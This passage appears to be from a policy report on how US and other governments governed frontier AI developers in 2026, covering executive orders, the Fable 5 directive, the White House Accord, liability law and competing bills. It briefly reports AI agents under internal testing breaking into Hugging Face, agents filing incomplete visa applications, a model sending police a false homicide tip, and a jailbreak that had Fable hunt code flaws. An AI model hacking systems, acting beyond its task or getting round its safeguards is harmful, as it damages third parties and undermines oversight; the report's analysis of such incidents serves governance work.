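Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Limiting the duty to large developers, as SB 53 does with most of its fuller requirements, would exempt start-ups until they grew.

Governments could also compare reports from victims with reports from developers. Hugging Face knew that an automated attacker had broken in, while OpenAI knew that it was testing models on hacking. If an agency had received both facts in mid-July, an official might have connected them before 20 July. To make such comparisons, the agency would need developers to report their riskiest tests as well as their largest training runs, and it would need staff who could review those reports within hours.

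ARI proposes regular reports on the automation of AI research, which no incident report would capture. AI companies hold the evidence of how fast this is happening and have commercial reasons to keep it private. ARI's plan borrows from the quarterly and urgent reports that publicly traded American companies file with the financial regulator.

Each quarter, developers would report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a person reviews. If the first figure rose from 20 to 45 per cent in three months while the second fell from 10 to 2, officials would see that AI systems were doing more of the work and people were checking less of it. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. Developers and officials would probably argue about what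 counts as material, at least until the regulator had seen enough filings to set a clear rule.

The filings would be confidential, with public summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but never penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. The regulator could follow up a worrying filing by examining the developer or sending in an accredited verifier with access to its internal records.

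## Government control by case-by-case dealings with companies

Officials can learn from reports what a company is doing, but reports don't give them the power to stop it. In 2026 the US government went further without waiting for Congress. It persuaded or ordered developers to delay, restrict or withdraw particular models, usually dealing with one or two companies at a time. These dealings are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether a government can manage a few developers without a special law.

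### The postponed order

Some developers already let government testers examine new models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement alarmed officials, and the White House drafted an executive order to make testing more formal.

The draft order asked developers to give the government 90 days with a new model before its public release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The National Security Agency would run classified tests, and security testers in industries such as finance and healthcare would also get early access. A former official told CyberScoop that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests, but that the government now felt ready to examine a model alone.

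On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an executive order the next afternoon, according to Lawfare's *AI Governance by Phone Call*. President Trump called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and worried about competition with China. His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him first (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority, but Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in the Lawfare article that it still could not survive "a few last-minute calls".

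### The order signed on 2 June

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, still more than the 14 that some in the industry wanted, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials who would be consulted.

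The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners.
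4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who may then have it for some time before the public does. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

Under the order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their products, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He expected the order to apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability.

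Others worried about how officials would use the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said he would watch for attempts to make companies change their products for partisan ends. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the order should not become a way to punish companies for political or arbitrary reasons.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a government directive barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

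CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because a company that sells to hundreds of millions of people can't check all their nationalities in an evening.

According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, the government used a private "is-informed" letter from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. BIS normally publishes lists of goods and technologies that need an export licence. An is-informed letter lets it tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, without first changing the public rules. In Schneider's view, a concern about the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently prompted the letter. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also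 trains competing models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

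This account comes from a company with a product to defend, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check it. Anthropic also said that the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If that is true, cooperating with the testers did not protect the company from losing its product three days after release.

Anthropic complied but publicly disagreed. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this directive did not meet that standard.

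The uncertainty also affected Anthropic's customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggested that businesses prepare to block or reroute any software that let international employees reach the models until the directive's scope became clearer. It also recommended that they record when they cut off access.

### GPT-5.6

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, hoping this would lead to a public launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* quotes a memo, obtained by The Information, in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman added that this was "not our preferred long term model".

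| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervened | Commerce Department | White House |
| Form | Binding directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after Fable's launch | Before launch |
| Apparent reason | A way around Fable's safeguards | The model's advanced capabilities |
| Customers with access | None | Those the government approved |

A source told Gold that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. The voluntary framework from the June order did not exist yet, and AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called the government's approach in the Fable case "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

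The restrictions were temporary. By November anyone could buy Fable 5.2, and OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers. But a company can change its safeguards between versions, so the later sales don't show whether officials had changed their minds about the original risk or the companies had fixed it.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the testing framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that they had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to hear about it at a meeting the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

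The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. They ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts might need to stay secret for national security, but calls for the standards, structure and operating details to be published. The signatories also feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

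In late September the White House reportedly made another informal request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to secure US systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That reason makes sense if a model has found flaws in American software, but a delay gives Britain's AISI less time to find problems before release.

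### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord. Later White House statements list xAI under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord was voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves".

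Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but it warned the companies that officials would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

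The task force's first case involved Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". The task force was also considering compulsory incident reports.

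On 3 December the companies agreed to some deadlines for carrying out the Accord. By 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for their internal controls, and would aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

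The dates make the promises easier to check. But the companies hire their own auditors, who could start work a month before common auditing standards exist.

### The encryption discoveries

The meeting on 3 December also dealt with a more urgent problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had made such discoveries and urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption.

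Weeks earlier, the NSA had gone further in private, asking both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. OpenAI had reportedly already sealed off its cryptography research from the rest of the company, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*.

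The companies' joint statement supports the NSA's advice on encryption but also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It adds that "American labs are not the only research labs". This may be a polite objection to the reported pause. Everything the White House did in 2026 was also limited in this way, because a request to two companies in San Francisco does not slow a developer in China.

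### Why a few calls are enough

Officials could make these arrangements quickly because they had to deal with so few companies. Five companies received invitations to the May ceremony, six signed the Accord, and two received the reported request about cryptography. If a thousand companies could build such models, officials could not negotiate with each of them.

Each developer also has a lot to lose. Its income depends on a few models, so an order against one of them can cut off much of its business overnight. A simple calculation shows why a company might accept a request that it could legally refuse. The figures are invented. Suppose a limited release costs the company $300 million in lost sales. If it refuses, there is a probability *p* that the government responds with a binding order that costs it $900 million. The company does better financially by agreeing when:

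900*p* > 300, or *p* > 1/3

If the company puts the chance of an order at 10 per cent, the expected cost of refusing is $90 million, so it refuses. If it then sees a rival lose its newest model and raises that estimate to 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to $450 million, so it agrees. The Fable directive may have influenced OpenAI in this way, although OpenAI may also have agreed with officials about the danger. A company that expected to win in court, or that feared its own model, would calculate differently.

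Companies can call officials as easily as officials can call them. In May, calls to the president from a few technology leaders apparently helped postpone an order that would not have required them to do anything.

### Speed and flexibility

Case-by-case control is fast. Anthropic withdrew its models on the day it received the directive, whereas one bill before Congress would give large developers a year to publish their first safety frameworks. Officials could also choose a different response for each problem. They restricted who could use GPT-5.6 and had Anthropic help clean up after the visa applications. They didn't have to agree in advance on what counts as a dangerous capability, which legislators and standards committees have found difficult.

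The encryption discoveries are the strongest case for this flexibility. No legislator would have thought to write a rule for them, and a public hearing about how to respond could have helped attackers. But a law can allow for secrecy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. The inventor can appeal and seek compensation, and the order normally expires after a year unless officials renew it. Congress could put similar limits on secret orders to AI developers.

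Nobody knows whether the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If attackers did little with these models, the government may have acted just in time, or the models may never have been very dangerous. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could find the same flaws as Fable. If so, removing Fable did little to stop attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders. If the government had evidence of something worse, the withdrawal might have been justified.

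The episode shows that the government could get two leading developers to hold back products without a frontier statute. Neither company refused, so it is unclear what would have happened if one had. Controls on release also did not cover one of the year's most serious incidents. In July, while officials were designing a process for testing models before release, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face.

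### Secret criteria and unequal treatment

A company can't meet a standard it can't see, and the June order classified both the tests and the threshold for a covered model. Test questions may need to stay secret, but the government has much less reason to hide how long a review takes, who makes the decision or what a company can do to change the result. Anthropic said that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop new releases across the industry. Without published criteria, other developers couldn't know whether the same standard applied to them.

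The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, although it reportedly considered their models similarly capable. The difference could have an innocent explanation, since Fable was already on sale and officials believed someone had got around its safeguards, while OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6. But Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US military earlier that year, and outsiders can't be confident that this played no part in the directive unless they can see the government's reasons.

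Officials who approve access one customer at a time can also treat customers unequally, because they decide which businesses get the best tools first. A bank with contacts in Washington might get a model that finds flaws in its software weeks before a smaller competitor does. Officials can reasonably put hospitals and power companies first, but publishing a list of priorities would make favouritism easier to spot.

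### Legal authority and appeals

Even before the June order, lawyers questioned whether the executive branch could vet models at all. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and co-author of the spending-trigger proposal, discussed the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority on a Lawfare podcast, according to the show notes for Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026).

The clause against licensing limits how officials can interpret the order's section on frontier models, but it does not take away powers they have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Fable ten days after Trump signed the order. Export law may not suit this purpose, however. A foreign customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. A court might doubt that this counts as exporting the model.

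Anthropic would have struggled to get a court ruling. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute that lets courts review federal agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had agreed to a request. When a company agrees, a judge has no formal decision to review, even if the company felt it had no real choice. A customer the government refused to approve might not learn why.

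### When officials change their minds

Case-by-case arrangements also depend heavily on who is in office. Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and Warner complained in June that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo" what it had dismantled. Policy shifted again within months under the same president, from a hands-off approach to reviews before release and then to a task force considering compulsory reports. Developers plan data centres and training runs years ahead, so they may find such changes harder to manage than a strict but stable rule.

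Clayton has cited the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Congress created both agencies and gave them legal powers that remain when a new president takes office. The task force has no comparable legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors one of the bills that would replace this practice, objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless it does, a signatory that misses the January deadline will break its promise to the president without breaking the law.

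## What existing law reaches and what a dedicated statute would add

Whatever happens to the Accord, its signatories must still follow the laws that apply to every business. Laws on negligence, consumer protection, computer crime and export control apply to frontier AI whether or not Congress passes a dedicated statute. How much these laws can do depends on the stage a system has reached.

### Training

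A company in the United States does not need permission to train a model, however dangerous the model might be. Among general laws, copyright has probably cost developers the most at the training stage. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case concerned how the company got its data and did not depend on how dangerous the model was.

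Export controls come closer to addressing the danger. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which affects who can train a frontier model but not how carefully anyone trains one. Even so, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. The approved total is about 29 times the 30,000 chips in the earlier training example, though none had shipped by that date. In November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

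In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would not have affected careless training within the United States.

People who live near a dangerous factory can sometimes get a court order before anything goes wrong, if they can show that serious harm is likely and imminent. Someone who feared a training run could try the same, but the company would hold most of the evidence.

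### Use inside the company

While a model is used only inside the company, general law mostly applies only if something gets out, as happened in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. That breach might have amounted to a string of white-collar felonies if a human had carried it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes those who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An AI agent can't be a defendant, and nothing known about the case suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent. Knowingly sending police a false homicide tip is also an offence, but the same difficulty arises with the one that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia,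 which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions.

Negligence doesn't require intent. To win a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. No accepted standard defines reasonable care in testing AI agents that can hack. Courts in many states also refuse damages for financial losses, such as staff time spent cleaning up, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

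Some members of Congress want to make such lawsuits easier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators.

General law hardly applies to an AI model whose effects stay inside the company developing it. The company could hand most of its AI research to the model, with very little human review, and no customer or neighbour would have a claim against the company.

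### Release

American developers don't need general approval to sell a chatbot, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

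The FTC can act before anyone is hurt, because the law covers likely injury. The ban on deception also gives some force to voluntary promises, since a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use may be misleading its customers.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, Engadget reports. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before.

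The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It gets an order requiring the company to change the practice, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force on AI, which makes it harder to separate the agency's enforcement from the administration's informal dealings with the same companies.

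Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, in some cases even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product-liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. In the EU, a new directive treats software and AI as products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

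### Use by others

General law is strongest once people other than the developer use a system. Someone who breaks into a bank's computers commits the same crime whichever model they used. A lender can't discriminate by race, whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. These rules don't depend on a compute threshold, so they also cover start-ups and people who alter open-weight models, which a frontier statute might not cover.

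Holding a developer liable for a customer's crime is harder. Courts often treat the criminal's choice as the cause of the harm, unless the developer should have foreseen the crime. The victim would also have to show that the developer's model made a difference, which is difficult if the attacker also used other models and a textbook.

Even a developer that is sure to lose in court can't pay more than it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the public would gain from a $300 million safeguard that removed the risk. But if the developer's assets are worth $100 billion, its expected payment is only $100 million, and the safeguard would cost it three times what it saved. Liability gives much better incentives for losses below $100 billion, which the company could pay in full.

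### What frameworks, audits and European powers add

Dedicated laws can apply before anyone is injured because they can require developers to plan for dangers. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow its own safety framework, which covers how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models' parameters and manages the risks of internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

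Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

The frameworks could also strengthen general law. A court deciding what a reasonable developer would have done can compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework and those of its rivals. Before the frameworks existed, a jury would have had to rely mostly on experts hired by each side.

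Illinois's SB 315 will add annual compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes. An independent auditor can check whether staff follow a published policy, which the researchers who scored the White House commitments could not do from public documents. But a compliance audit does not test whether the policy is any good, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

The EU's AI Act lets officials examine the model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models:

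1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes. It can demand access through the developer's software interface or to source code.
3. It can tell the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
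4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with €50 billion in revenue could therefore be fined €1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's powers are weakest where American general law is also weak. The safety chapter of the code of practice fills part of that gap for the companies that signed it.

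In early December 2026, the European enforcement powers had been in force for only four months. In the United States, general law had produced more visible action than the dedicated statutes. The FTC and eight attorneys general were pursuing frontier developers under consumer law, while SB 53 had led to one public allegation by a watchdog group. One reason is that consumer-protection agencies already have lawyers, investigators and decades of precedent.

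### Four American proposals

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan had written that Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support the earlier draft, according to LawAI. Another sponsor, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, defended the bill by saying it focused on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spared start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

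It competes with Anthropic's draft bill, ARI's blueprint and a proposal for federal charters from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat.

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who checks it | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers, above a minimum set by the Commerce Department | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
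| Anthropic's draft | Developers, in published safety plans | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| ARI blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| Jayapal's charters | Congress and a new charter authority | Government test facilities, officials and certified nonprofits | Federal officials, by refusing approval or ordering a shutdown |

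The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It would also set a goal for the largest developers that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That goal is hard to apply. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 200, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50.

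Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a private verifier would judge whether the largest developers met the goal. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not edit the findings first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and could prefer one with a reputation for leniency.

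ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers today. In the second phase, the developer would choose one accredited verifier to work alongside the government in each area of risk. In the third phase, the government would assign another verifier to replace most of its own checks. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

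Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while its market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines partly support his objection. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if Commerce issued that licence on the day it finished the rules, about 18 months could pass before any verifier started work.

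The proposals differ most on the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's law, but requires the risk to be present or impending. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

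No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A directive like the one against Fable would then have needed written reasons and conditions for lifting it. If the government's only evidence was a jailbreak that exposed minor, known flaws, as Anthropic believed, that evidence would almost certainly not have justified the directive. Officials might still have used export controls by giving a different reason.

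Anthropic's draft uses a similar definition of disaster but would require Commerce to persuade a judge before it could halt a model, according to Baker Botts. This would protect developers from hasty or political orders, but it could also delay a halt by hours or days when a model is already attacking computers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this protection because it lost two products to a government directive in June, but customers who depended on those products also had an interest in it.

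Jayapal's framework would require much more. Companies would have to prove in isolated government facilities that their high-risk systems are safe, then get federal approval before release. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and no company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

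This is the only one of the four proposals that directly targets industry concentration. It is the least finished, since it doesn't define "AI company". A vote by Congress on each large company would invite the favouritism that a statute is supposed to reduce. Early in the 19th century, American state legislatures granted bank charters one at a time, and applicants often won them with bribes and political favours. New York replaced that system in 1838 with a general law open to any bank that met its conditions.

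### After the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A new law is now more likely, but still far from certain.

President Trump can veto any bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would be about 31 votes short in the House and about 11 short in the Senate. If the Senate keeps its rule that most bills need 60 votes to advance, Democrats would need four Republican senators even to get a bill to him.

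According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The bill will lapse and need to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office on 3 January.

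Anthropic's bill was still a private draft in November, and neither the ARI blueprint nor Jayapal's framework had become a bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu was pressing for a vote on his AI Kill Switch Act before January, and that he will have more influence over the agenda as the new chair of the House Democratic caucus. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House and wants federal safety standards with independent checks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency.

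### Resilience instead of a frontier law

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that regulation should target developers at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They expect AI to be similarly slow, especially in risky settings such as hospitals, where regulators and managers demand evidence before they trust a new tool. That would give society time to adjust its ordinary rules.

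Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be honest marketing or part of a fraud. Email filters, browsers and banks have more of that context and can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. Attempts to restrict dangerous models to a few companies are hard to enforce, and they leave society dependent on those companies never making a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning stronger defences and institutions that can recover from surprises.

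The events of 2026 give them some support. Hugging Face stopped the July attack itself, without relying on any state or federal frontier law. Stronger defences will also help against open-weight models, whatever Congress does.

But slow adoption also affects defenders. A hospital may take months to test and install a software update, while an attacker can use new tools without going through procurement. Like Howard's proposal, this one deals poorly with harm that begins inside a developer's laboratory.

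Resilience is enough only if most hospitals, banks and water companies repair serious flaws before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, and we can measure whether they do. Resilience is harder to achieve in biology, because nobody can update human bodies like software, and a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that society could recover when defences fail, though they don't have to show that defences always work.

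### Private rules in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for a spending trigger, suggests a different bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks general law itself may be the greater danger, because juries and judges with no expertise in AI could set safety standards one lawsuit at a time, years after the events, and with different results in each state.

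Under his plan, a government body would license private organisations to write and enforce safety standards. A developer could choose to join one, and if it met the standards, it would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government would monitor the private organisations and revoke the licence of any that did its job badly. The developers that organisation had certified would then lose their protection.

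Private bodies could update their standards in weeks and pay salaries that attract engineers from the industry. Developers would have a financial reason to help these bodies work. The plan also suits an industry with few firms, since one or two private bodies could know each firm well.

The incentive to join depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. Suppose joining costs a company $40 million a year. If it faces a 20 per cent yearly chance of losing a $500 million case, the protection is worth $100 million a year and it joins. If the chance is only 5 per cent because courts rarely hold developers liable for what customers do, the protection is worth $25 million and the company stays out. The plan therefore gives developers the least reason to join if general law is as weak as many of its critics think.

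Competition between private bodies could also lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their securities and could choose the most generous one, and many securities with top grades later collapsed. Ball relies on the threat that a lenient body would lose its licence to prevent this. The government would need enough expertise to spot a lenient body, and would have to be willing to revoke a licence that several major developers depended on. Meanwhile, victims would have lost some of their right to sue, which is why ARI rejects any immunity for developers that pass its checks.

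Private governance has no real track record in frontier AI yet. The best evidence for it would be a case in which a private body refused to certify a large, paying client because of a serious fault, and the client fixed the fault instead of switching to another certifier.

### Waiting in Britain and Japan

Some governments have not legislated. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no such bill.

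There is a reasonable case for the delay. Most frontier developers are American, and Britain is a small enough market that some might postpone a launch there to avoid new duties. AISI has built unusual expertise through voluntary cooperation. It tested several of the most capable models of 2026 and published results that other governments could use. A bill drafted in 2024 might have focused on the size of training runs and left out the hacking agents that now cause most concern.

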